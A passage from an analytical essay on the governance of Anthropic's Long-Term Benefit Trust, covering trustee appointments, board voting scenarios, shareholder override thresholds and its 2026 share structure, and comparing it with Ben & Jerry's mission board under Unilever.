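Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the trust, describe its legal form in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Most trusts exist for named beneficiaries, such as a family's children, who can sue if the trustees misuse the money. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which has no beneficiaries and exists to achieve an aim. Its aim, like the company's, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, while balancing the financial interests of shareholders and the interests of people the company affects.

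The trustees are therefore not a pure safety body. OpenAI's directors in 2023 owed their duty to the mission alone, whereas Anthropic's trustees must also care whether shareholders make money. In the example of the three-month delay that costs $1 billion, trustees could in good conscience support a board that waited or a board that did not. (The mission itself was once vaguer. The company's 2021 charter promised AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed.)

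Five trustees have votes. A sixth, a Delaware trust company, only handles administration and keeps the Trust under Delaware law. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year's search, and the trustees have elected their own successors since then. Each serves one year at a time. Before appointing anyone, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but do not need their agreement.

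The lawyers present the short terms as a form of accountability, because each trustee has to satisfy the others every year. But that includes any trustee who makes trouble for the company, and the other trustees must consult the chief executive about any new appointment. A single longer term would have given trustees more independence.

The company can sue the trustees if they break the Trust's rules, and so can shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a June 2024 post from the website AI Lab Watch, at first treated this as a possible way for shareholders to subvert the Trust. An independent adviser later told its author that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if trustees misbehave. That seems right, but the arrangement still gives nobody outside the company a way to act if the trustees do nothing. The attorneys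 general could press OpenAI because its nonprofit is a charity. Anthropic's lawyers used a Delaware statute for noncharitable trusts, so Delaware's attorney general probably can't press Anthropic in the same way.

### What the trustees get to know

Anthropic must tell the Trust in advance about certain actions that could greatly change the company or its business. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The 2024 version of the certificate required five calendar days' notice for a transfer of half the voting power or more. By comparison, the OpenAI Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control.

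The trustees get notice of a proposed deal but cannot veto it. If they dislike the deal, they have to persuade the directors or replace some of them, and five days is very little time to find people willing to join a board in the middle of a dispute. A standing list of candidates would help, but outsiders don't know whether the trustees keep one.

A separate agreement lets the trustees ask the company for any information or resources they reasonably need, a power that Morley and colleagues call broad. Anthropic may refuse some requests, such as those that would expose customers' confidential information or take effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit. Under the safety policy in force in 2025, the company consulted the Trust about changes to that policy and, before releasing a new model, gave it reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards.

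The Trust gives advice as well as receiving it. Anthropic describes the Trust's job as choosing directors and advising the board and leadership on the benefits and risks of advanced AI. In 2026 the Trust's advice covered limits on a model's release. Anthropic expected trustees to intervene in rare cases with very large consequences, such as whether managers would test a model for catastrophic risks or rush to be first to market, but not in ordinary commercial decisions.

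Nearly all of this information comes from the company that the trustees are supposed to check. They are somewhat better placed than OpenAI's directors were in 2023, because they have a written right to ask for information. But they still have to know what to ask about, and the first trustees all had demanding jobs elsewhere.

### Slow appointments

The Trust's main power is to choose people, and it has used that power slowly.

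| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic names the first trustees: Neil Buddy Shah (chair), Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves the Trust |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute |
| May 2024 | Anthropic announces the Trust's first director, Jay Kreps of the data company Confluent |
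| July 2024 | The Trust may elect a second director |
| November 2024 | The Trust may elect a majority |
| 2025 | Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joins the board as the Trust's appointee |
| 13 February 2026 | Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, joins the board |
| 14 April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joins, and Anthropic says that the Trust's appointees form a majority |
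| 22 May 2026 | Kreps leaves the board |
| 21 October 2026 | The physicist Christopher Stubbs joins the Trust |

The first director was due to be elected in September 2023, but Kreps joined about eight months later. The second seat was vacant from July 2024 into the following year. The longest delay was in reaching a majority. The Trust was entitled to one from November 2024 but did not have it until 17 months later, when Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment. By then the board had grown from five seats to seven, so a majority required four appointees instead of three.

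The Trust's appointees held a majority for 38 days, until Kreps left and they had three of the six filled seats. By 7 October, four and a half months later, the trustees had not filled his seat. loops presumed that Kreps had a conflict of interest.

Defenders of the Trust point out that the right to fill a seat comes with no deadline. A strong candidate may need months to sell shares in a competitor, and a hasty appointment to a board that meets a few times a year can do more harm than a vacancy. This is a fair defense of the eight months before Kreps but a weaker one of the 17 months, because electing directors is the trustees' only hard power, and for all that time they left the founders and investors with most of the votes. The trustees may have been content with the board as it was, in which case the delay did little harm, but outsiders had no way to know whether they were.

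It is also unclear who the four appointees of April 2026 were. Anthropic had said that the Trust chose Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan, but it did not mention the Trust when it announced Liddell. loops infers by elimination that Liddell was the fourth. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics who reviewed the record in August 2026, first made the same inference but then thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister. If he is right, the majority included one of the people the Trust is supposed to oversee. The Liddell reading fits the September certificate better, since common shareholders elect two directors and the two Amodeis are the obvious pair. The votes below are based on that reading.

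The Trust had trouble filling its own seats too. By June 2024 it had replaced neither Matheny nor Christiano. It later added several people, including the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, but in August 2026 Kingston found only three trustees: Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. He wondered whether investors had voted to shrink the Trust, but apparently they had not, because Anthropic's later prospectus still describes a body of five, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Stubbs, whose appointment CNA reported, would have brought the number of trustees to four.

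Kingston worried more about expertise. The original five trustees included Christiano, the alignment researcher who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. None of the three in August 2026 had a comparable background. Bernanke and Fontaine can judge economic disruption and foreign policy well. But if the company's safety researchers told them that a new model might be deceiving its testers, they would have to rely on someone else to judge how serious that was.

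### Three votes against three

As of early October 2026, common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei to two of the seven seats, and investors with voting preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi to a third. The other four seats belonged to the Trust. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan held three of them, and the fourth was vacant.

Each director has one vote. Under the certificate of incorporation, a chief executive who is also a director, as Amodei is, gets an extra vote to break a tie. He loses the extra vote, but keeps his ordinary one, on any matter in which he has a conflict of interest.

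Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a model next week and the Trust's three directors want three more months of tests. If the Amodeis and Razavi support the managers, the vote is three to three. A tied proposal fails on a board without a casting vote, but here Amodei votes again and the release goes ahead by four votes to three. If the Trust had a fourth appointee who agreed with the other three, its side would win four to three.

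A vote on his dismissal would go differently because he would have a clear conflict of interest. Without the casting vote, a tie would defeat the motion. The Trust's three directors could win only if he stayed out of the meeting, which would leave five directors present and make three votes a majority. If he attended but abstained, they would still need four votes because six directors would be present.

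| Proposal | Six directors, one seat vacant | Seven directors |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model that the Trust's appointees oppose | 3–3, carried by Amodei's casting vote | 3–4, fails |
| Delay a release, with only the Trust's appointees in favour | 3–3, defeated by Amodei's casting vote | 4–3, passes |
| Dismiss Amodei, with everyone voting | 3–3, no casting vote, fails | 4–3, passes |
| Dismiss Amodei, who stays away | 3–2, passes | 4–2, passes |

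Besides losing the Trust a vote, the vacancy may also have left its appointees without a quorum. Vacant seats normally count towards the total, so a board of seven needs four directors present by default. Under that rule, the Trust's three appointees could not hold a valid meeting by themselves, and the Amodeis and Razavi could have blocked a dismissal by not turning up. A fourth appointee would have allowed the Trust's directors to meet without them. The bylaws might set a different quorum.

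The trustees could have solved both problems at any time by electing a fourth director. They could also have replaced an appointee who refused to vote their way. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, because their power is over who sits in the Trust's seats. They also have no power over Amodei's seat on the board, which came from the common shareholders, so he would have remained a director after being dismissed as chief executive.

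Until September 2026, another rule could have prevented the Trust's directors from acting alone, even with all their seats filled. According to loops, earlier versions of the certificate referred to a list of matters that needed the approval of either the investors' director or 61% of the directors. The Trust's directors would have fallen short with three of five seats (60%) or four of seven (57%), so they would have needed the support of Razavi or one of the Amodeis. The 61% threshold is hard to explain as an accident. The list is in an unpublished contract, the Investors' Rights Agreement, so outsiders could not tell whether it included dismissing the chief executive. Anthropic removed the rule from the certificate in September, but the contract may still give Razavi some special powers.

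In the days after OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not. According to Time, one of his reasons was that directors elected by the Trust owe duties to shareholders, as the other directors do, so they probably could not take such a drastic step.

This is unconvincing as a point of law, because directors of ordinary companies also owe duties to shareholders and often dismiss chief executives. OpenAI's directors said that they could not rely on Altman's candour, which would be a good reason to dismiss him even at a company run purely for profit. Time also concluded that the Trust's directors would face much the same incentives as their colleagues, but this overlooks that the trustees can remove Hastings, so he has to keep them happy rather than the investors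 who elect some of the other directors.

Israel's assurance may also have weakened the board's power, which depends partly on whether staff and investors expect the board to use it and would accept the result. After hearing that a dismissal was impossible, they would probably have treated one as a coup.

### Who can end the Trust

A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a "failsafe". In 2023 neither the company nor its lawyers said how large the majority must be, and critics argued that a Trust that investors might be able to abolish at will could be nearly powerless. The threat of abolition alone could keep trustees from doing anything shareholders disliked.

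*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* published the missing numbers in 2024, after its author obtained the certificate from the state of Delaware. Shareholders could reach the required majority in either of two ways, and both became harder in November 2025.

| | All voting shareholders together | Or each of these groups separately |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2025 | 75% of the votes | A majority of the founders' voting shares, of the Series A shares (from the first large funding round) and of the other voting preferred shares |
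| From November 2025 | 85% of the votes | 75% of the founders' voting shares, 50% of Series A and 75% of the other voting preferred shares |

The Trust's own shares do not count, and neither do shares without votes. Excluding non-voting shares removes one of the critics' main fears, that Amazon and Google would force a change. Israel told Time that neither company held voting stock, although together they had invested some $6 billion by 2024. The shares from the funding round led by purchases from FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange that was the main buyer, also carried no votes.

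The group route depends heavily on the founders. The prospectus shows that each of the seven holds about a seventh of their combined shares. If their voting shares were split the same way under the earlier certificate, five founders would have had about 71% of those shares, so at least six would have had to agree. Holders of more than 15% of the votes can block the route through all shareholders together. Investors could not easily have abolished the Trust by either route against the founders' wishes, and the founders would have needed most of the voting investors to abolish it.

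A change to the Trust's provisions in the certificate also needed the approval of 75% of the board, which meant five directors out of six or six out of seven. Two of the Trust's appointees could therefore have blocked it.

The post's author was reassured by these numbers and came to think the thresholds reasonable. But the numbers don't settle the matter, because they apply to the certificate, and the Trust also has its own founding document, the Trust Agreement. loops found nothing in the September 2026 certificate that lets shareholders override the Trust. The certificate allows Class T shares to become ordinary shares only with the Trust's consent. If shareholders can act without the trustees, as Anthropic and its lawyers both say, the power must be in the Trust Agreement. Morley and colleagues write that the certificate, the Trust Agreement and the related contracts all use the same procedures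 for changes. The figure for the Trust Agreement is therefore probably 85% too, but it is unknown whether the Trust's directors could also block a change to it.

Defenders see the failsafe as a sensible precaution. Anthropic calls the Trust an experiment and says such designs seldom work the first time. Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor who advised the company, told Time that even the best designs sometimes fail. Trustees who choose their own successors could become careless or use their power for their own purposes, and no voter or regulator could remove them. Fried and Reiter's criticism of mission boards, that they may do harm while answering to nobody, would then apply in full.

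The defenders are right that someone must be able to correct the trustees. It is less clear that shareholders should have that power, since the Trust exists to restrain them. A court or a public official could have had it instead, perhaps with a duty to hear shareholders first.

How much the failsafe weakens the Trust depends on the dispute. If the directors imposed a three-month delay, some founders and investors would be angry, but others would agree with the directors or think the matter too small to justify rewriting the company's constitution. Reaching 85 per cent would be very hard, and the delay would be over before anyone had organised the vote.

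Founders and investors might, however, be able to reverse the dismissal of a popular chief executive. If Anthropic's other founders reacted to Amodei's dismissal as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, and the voting investors joined them, they could reach the threshold, change the Trust and bring him back through a new board. Trustees would have to allow for this before acting. They would be safest if they won over two founders beforehand, which would block the group route, though an 85% vote of everyone else might still be possible.

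The failsafe also does not affect Anthropic's need for money. In 2024, Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, asked what the board would do if Anthropic ran short of capital to keep up with its rivals. He expected the directors to feel obliged to accept a deal with a big technology company or some other unwelcome condition. Investors with no votes could set those terms, and the Trust's appointees would have to accept them or let the company collapse.

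### The documents that outsiders could not read

Anyone could order the certificate of incorporation from Delaware, and private individuals posted copies online. Three other documents that affect the Trust's power were still unpublished in early October 2026.

- The Trust Agreement sets the rules for trustees. It presumably contains the shareholders' override and the number of trustees needed to elect a director, and it could contain further limits on who may become a trustee.
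- The Voting Agreement appears to include the Trust as a party. Such contracts often commit shareholders to vote for particular people as directors, so this one might restrict the trustees' choice. It also defines who counts as a founder for the thresholds above.
- The Investors' Rights Agreement may require the consent of the investors' director for some decisions.

The Voting Agreement could undermine the calculations in this section more than anything else. If it obliged the trustees to accept management's candidates, the Trust's four seats would give it much less control than the certificate suggests. There is no evidence that it did. Anthropic could have ruled this out by publishing the agreement, and loops urged it to do so at once instead of waiting for the stock market listing to make the documents public.

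## Anthropic's stock market filing: founders, trust, staff and investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its registration statement, the document a company must file in the United States before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two centres of control, the Trust and the seven co-founders. The Trust still elects most of the directors, and a new special share gives the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else that goes to shareholders.

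### From the first draft to the first day of trading

The company then went public, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November under the ticker ANT. On 10 November, Anthropic had planned to sell about 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but it sold about 980 million at $83, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record. Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and three other chip companies bought a further $26 billion of shares privately.

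The price and size of the offering changed between October and November, but the main terms on control did not. On the first day of trading, the founders' share still carried 50.1% of the vote, and the Trust elected four of the seven directors.

Those terms had changed a good deal before October. Anthropic also released its earlier confidential drafts, which Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares. The first draft had no founder share and left control with the Trust. A later draft added the founder share, with no expiry date. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking its existing shareholders to approve the change. Founder control was therefore added late to a design that had relied on the Trust for three years.

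In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to discount the stock. There was little sign of a discount in November, when the shares sold above the planned range and opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, before giving up part of the gain. But the offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options and similar rights, which was less than the $2 trillion people had been talking about in early October. Nobody can know what investors would have paid for the same company with ordinary shares.

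### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one of them is for sale.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes on general matters | Part in electing directors | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders personally and other shareholders | One per share, 49.9% in total | Votes on three of seven seats, but Class F can outvote it | Full |
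| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | None | Same as Class A |
| T | The Trust | None | Elects and removes four of seven directors | None |
| F | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company | 50.1% | Decides the other three seats | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None, apart from certain limited matters | None | None |

Class N shares let a business partner own a large part of Anthropic without voting rights. Amazon and Google, which each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, are the obvious candidates for this class because neither held voting stock in 2024. Class N shares sold to an unrelated buyer generally convert to Class A shares, which the buyer can vote.

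Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains from the final prospectus that the Class F share's number of votes adjusts so that it always carries 50.1% of the total. If investors hold 10 billion Class A shares, the Class F share counts for about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic then issues another 2 billion Class A shares, the Class F share's count rises to about 12.05 billion. In most companies founders lose influence each time the company sells new shares, but here the founders keep their majority however many the company sells.

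The Trust and the founders together choose the entire board, but their powers can't be added up as if they were percentages of the same vote, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. The Trust chooses four directors without a vote from the founders, but it has no vote on a merger or a shareholder proposal.

Anthropic gives its employees Class E stock, which pays nothing and carries a vote on very few matters. Popular AI describes these matters as "specified protections".

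### How seven founders cast one vote

The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how the LLC uses the share. A majority normally decides, although some decisions need more than that. Dario Amodei therefore needs the votes of at least three other members to direct the 50.1%.

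If the founders do not reach a majority, the share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, provided enough of those have voted. Seven founders can deadlock on a yes-or-no question only if someone abstains. Once one founder has left, the remaining six could split three to three, and the Class A shareholders would then decide. Legal 500 praises this generous rule, but founders who have worked together for more than five years may never trigger it.

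The founders also own Class A shares, which they can vote as they please. According to figures in Financial Express, they hold about 1.7 billion between them, including some stock options. That is roughly 13% of the shares outstanding at the time of the offering. Together with the Class F shares, these would give the founders about 56% of the general vote, or more if many of the outstanding shares are non-voting Class N shares.

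### Investors want a delayed model released

Take the earlier example of the three-month delay that costs $1 billion. Suppose Anthropic's board agrees to wait and the investors are furious.

1. They could put a resolution to a shareholder vote. If every Class A holder except the founders supported it, they would still have less than half of the votes.
2. They could try to replace directors. Four of the seven belong to the Trust, and Founder LLC can outvote them on the other three.
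3. They could back a takeover by a bidder who promises to release the model. The bidder could buy every Class A share and still not control the board. Anthropic warned investors that its structure may obstruct an unwanted merger or tender offer, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.
4. They could sue over the directors' duty to balance shareholders' interests against the mission. Now that Anthropic is listed, plaintiffs need only $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. But directors can easily satisfy that duty.

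Investors who sued Anthropic for misleading them would also have to contend with its prospectus, in which the company warns more plainly than most that it may choose to forgo profit. Pursuing its public benefit could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, the company said, according to NDTV Profit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a draft that Reuters saw in September, in which Anthropic added that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests" and reduce the value of Class A shares.

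So the investors have no legal way to force the release. They can sell their shares, which would hurt Anthropic more the sooner it needs to raise money. The company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing and the private sale brought in about $105 billion more. It has committed to buy or lease about $895 billion of goods and services, nearly all of them for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It could easily afford the delay in the example. Even three months without any revenue would cost about $17 billion at the third-quarter rate. A halt of two or three years would be much harder to afford, because Anthropic would have to pay for data centres it was not using or persuade suppliers to release it from its contracts.

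Anthropic's customers are a second source of pressure. Five of them supplied a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek summary of the prospectus. One of these five would have more influence over the board than most shareholders if it wanted the delayed model and could get something similar from a competitor.

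On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds the prospectus less reassuring. In his reading, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. He also thinks the company plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety, and that its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI before its rivals do.

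The two accounts are compatible, since a company can hold back an unsafe model and still refuse to slow down for the sake of slowing down. In practice, the two kinds of delay are hard to tell apart, because a board rarely knows that a model is unsafe when it knows that more testing might find a problem and that a competitor is about to launch.

### The Trust wants a new chief executive

In late 2023, shortly after OpenAI's crisis, TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the Trust "could not remove the CEO or President" or any other employee. This is true of the trustees, who have no authority over management or strategy, but it leaves out what the directors they elect can do. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it designed the Trust, told TheWrap that a dismissal like Altman's could happen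 at Anthropic.

If the trustees lost confidence in Amodei, their four directors could outvote the other three. The founders' 50.1% would not help him, because shareholders do not vote on who runs the company from day to day.

This works only if the Trust fills all four of its seats. With one vacant, as in early October, a tied vote would have left him in office.

After being dismissed as chief executive, Amodei could stay on the board, since Founder LLC controls the seats that the Trust does not. His sister would still be president and chair of the board unless the directors dismissed her too. The seven founders could refuse to work with a successor, and much of the staff might follow them, as OpenAI's did. The Trust's directors would need a candidate whom Anthropic's researchers respected and who was willing to start with Amodei still on the board.

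The listing will let Anthropic's staff sell their shares without anyone having to arrange a buyer. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, it put at risk a private share sale that employees were waiting for. Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days after the listing to sell, and the co-founders up to a year, although employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. After that, an unhappy researcher can sell her shares in a morning and move to a competitor. Staff will also be able to see the share price fall during a board dispute, before the board has reached a decision.

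Suppliers have more at stake too. Several of the companies that bought shares in the private sale make or design AI chips. They gain both when Anthropic buys computing power and when its shares rise, which is the double interest that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes to superstakeholders. But Anthropic has several large suppliers, whereas OpenAI had one, so a single supplier would find it harder to do what Microsoft did in November 2023.

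### Founders and employees want to overrule the Trust

Mowshowitz lists among his ten main findings that the founders and employees together "can overrule" the Trust. If he is right, the Trust's majority on the board lasts only as long as those two groups allow it.

Mowshowitz does not specify in his list which vote they would use or what majority they would need. The cover of the registration statement gives no threshold either, and refers readers to the section "Description of Capital Stock". It does say that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, which leaves room for exceptions. Libnanews mentions that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment but does not give them. The claim should therefore be treated as Mowshowitz's reading until someone sets out the clause.

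Under the ordinary rules, the founders cannot use their 50.1% to remove the Trust's directors, because Class F shares carry no vote on those seats. Nor can they amend the certificate of incorporation on their own, because the board must first propose any amendment and the Trust's four directors would vote against it. Delaware law also gives a class of shares a separate vote on any amendment that would damage its rights, so the Trust could block the amendment as a shareholder.

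An override would therefore have to rest on something the Trust had already accepted, which could be a term of the Class T share or a clause in the Trust Agreement, where loops concluded that the earlier override must be. The earlier override had two routes, one of which required separate majorities of the founders and of the investors who held preferred shares. Preferred shares ordinarily become common stock when a company lists, so this route would have needed rewriting. Employees may have replaced the investors as the second group whose agreement the founders need. This is a guess, but it would explain why Anthropic created a class of shares with so little to vote on.

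The phrase "specified protections" suggests that Class E may instead give employees a veto over certain changes, such as a change to the Trust. Its main effect would then be to restrain the founders. One rule could fit both descriptions, because requiring consent from both founders and employees would let them act together but prevent the founders from acting alone.

The effect of such a rule would depend on what the dispute was about. If the Trust's directors dismissed a popular chief executive without explaining why, the staff would probably side with the chief executive. Support as broad as Altman's at OpenAI would meet almost any threshold. Anthropic's staff could then get their way by voting, without having to threaten to destroy their own company as OpenAI's staff did.

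If the Trust's directors instead delayed a model because tests showed it deceived users, the founders might struggle to win the vote. Many employees join Anthropic because they worry about such risks, and they can read the test results themselves. But they also own shares and report to the founders, so whether the ballot was secret would matter a great deal.

### Committees and the exemption for controlled companies

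Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Narasimhan's experience at Novartis is useful here because drug makers also have to test products that might hurt people and decide when they have tested them enough. Neither man is an AI researcher, so the committee depends on the company's scientists to explain what a worrying result means.

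OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but the Reuters report mentions no such power for Anthropic's committee. If the committee lacks that power, its two members would have to take their concerns to the full board, where they would need two more votes.

Nasdaq ordinarily requires a listed company to have an independent committee that nominates directors. It exempts a "controlled company", where one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. Her membership adds little to the founders' power, because they already control the election of the other three directors, though it looks bad for the president to help choose the people who supervise her. It would be a more serious problem if the committee also screened candidates for the Trust's seats.

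Reuters and UA.News attribute the exemption to the Trust's power to elect most of the board. Legal 500 attributes it to the founders' share, which Anthropic issued just before the offering so that the exemption would apply from listing. If the exemption depends on the founders' share, it should end when the share does, but if it depends on the Trust, it could continue for as long as the Trust can elect most of the board.

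### When the founders leave

The founders' control is meant to end eventually but has no deadline. Libnanews reports that the process begins once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. After another 450 days, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

The process would therefore not start until five of the seven founders had gone. With three left, any two would normally form a majority and could direct 50.1% of the votes in a company worth more than $1 trillion. The founders' check on one another would be weakest just before the share expired.

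Once the Class F shares are gone, Class A shareholders will decide general matters and elect the directors whom the Trust does not. The board will also be split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, so only one group is up for election each year. With seven seats, the groups would have two, two and three directors. Such staggered boards make directors less responsive to shareholders. Large American companies have mostly abandoned them for that reason, but Anthropic presumably wants that effect.

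The staggered terms will make little difference as long as the Trust elects four directors, since investors could win every other seat and still be in a minority. They would matter much more if the Trust were also gone, because a hostile bidder would have to win two annual elections in a row to get a majority of the board. That would give Anthropic at least a year to find another buyer or change the bidder's mind.

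Anthropic has considered the possibility that Class T passes to someone who does not share its mission. Directors would still have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose", according to Reuters. This protection is weak, because a hostile owner of Class T could choose directors who sincerely believed that faster releases benefit humanity, and those directors could satisfy their legal duty without slowing releases.

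Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, and he doubts that it is ready. He thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. None of the trustees in August 2026 was an alignment researcher, which supports his view.

### Protection from markets, or from everyone

Anthropic describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* points out that without the special share, the founders' combined stake would give them a limited voice among public shareholders. Investors who had paid $83 a share without considering AI safety could have elected three directors.

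But the Trust's share would already have stopped them from taking over the company. A merger or an amendment to the certificate needs the board's approval before it goes to shareholders, and four directors loyal to the Trust could refuse either. So Class F adds little protection against a hostile bidder as long as the trustees keep opposing the bid.

Class F does add some protection if the Trust's commitment to the mission weakens. Three directors elected by impatient investors would need to win over only one of the Trust's four to have a majority. Founders are safer in those seats for as long as they care about the mission. Class F also lets the founders block a merger that the Trust's directors support, which could save the mission if the trustees ever agreed to sell Anthropic to a less careful competitor.

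But the veto also protects the founders when they are wrong. They could block a merger with a more careful company, and nobody could vote them out of Founder LLC for it. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that the interests of the Trust, Founder LLC and the individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders. The founders have less reason than most to try to raise the share price, because they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Together, their shares were worth about $141 billion at the offer price, so each founder would keep roughly $4 billion after the donations. That is still a large personal interest, and the size of the donations also depends on the share price.

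A warning in the prospectus also supports the founders' case. Newmoney reports that Anthropic lists mission drift as a business risk, because competition, rapid growth or the departure of senior people could damage the culture it credits for its success. If Anthropic is right, investors also have some financial interest in the mission, and founder control may be worth accepting. This argument is convenient for founders, but investors readily bought the shares on these terms.

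The Trust's directors can still dismiss any founder, including Amodei, from his or her job despite the 50.1%, so the objection that the structure protects the founders from everyone is overstated on this point. Whether a dismissal would last depends on the override that Mowshowitz describes. The Trust could probably not keep a well-liked chief executive out for long if the founders need only a simple majority of employees, but a divided staff would be enough to protect its decision if they need something like the 85% in the earlier rule.

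## Ben and Jerry's under Unilever: an earlier board set up to guard a mission

According to Fried and Reiter, Ben & Jerry's was the only for-profit company before OpenAI and Anthropic to let people who choose their own successors overrule its investors for the sake of a mission. When Unilever bought the Vermont ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to leave the company's social mission in the care of an independent board. Unilever and the board kept their disagreements private for about twenty years, then fought in public over sales in the occupied Palestinian territories. By late January 2026, all the independent directors had gone.

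Fried and Reiter call such directors "self-appointed mission guardians". Organizations with a mission also control Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, but those companies have no profit-seeking investors to overrule. Hershey and Novo Nordisk do have such investors, but the aims of the trust and the foundation that control them seldom conflict with profit.

### What the board controlled and what Unilever kept

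Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben and Jerry's in 1978 and kept control after the company sold shares to the public in 1984. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, which attracted buyers. Unilever offered $43.60 a share, valuing the deal at $326 million, according to Just Food. Unilever also accepted an unusual division of powers.

| Matter | Who decides under the agreement of 2000 |
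|---|---|
| Finance, operations and anything not given to the board | Unilever |
| Choice of chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two directors in good faith |
| Social mission and integrity of the brand | The board has "primary responsibility" |
| New products, product standards, marketing and use of the trademark | The chief executive, but the board can veto what it reasonably finds inconsistent with the brand's integrity |
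| Charitable giving, guaranteed for at least ten years | The board |
| Choice of independent directors | The sitting independent directors |

Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats, one of them with the chief executive, and independent "Class I" directors held the other nine. Unilever could remove a Class I director only if a majority of the Class I directors asked for it in writing. The independent directors and Ben and Jerry's charitable foundation later sued Unilever together. Their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) quotes Unilever's former chief counsel, Ronald Soiefer, who said the board was permanent: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

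The board could object, veto and speak, but it was not a managerial board because it could not hire or dismiss the chief executive. Every employee answered to someone Unilever had chosen. When the companies announced the sale, Food Online (2000) reported that two of the directors could sue Unilever at Unilever's expense to enforce the agreement.

For two decades this arrangement was enough to protect the mission. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that the closure would betray the social mission, and the board says Unilever gave way. The directors also say they resisted cheaper ingredients. They considered suing Unilever more than once but did not.

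### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, and he also supplied Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in the settlements. Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers because of where they live, so Zinger could not easily stop selling there while selling everywhere else.

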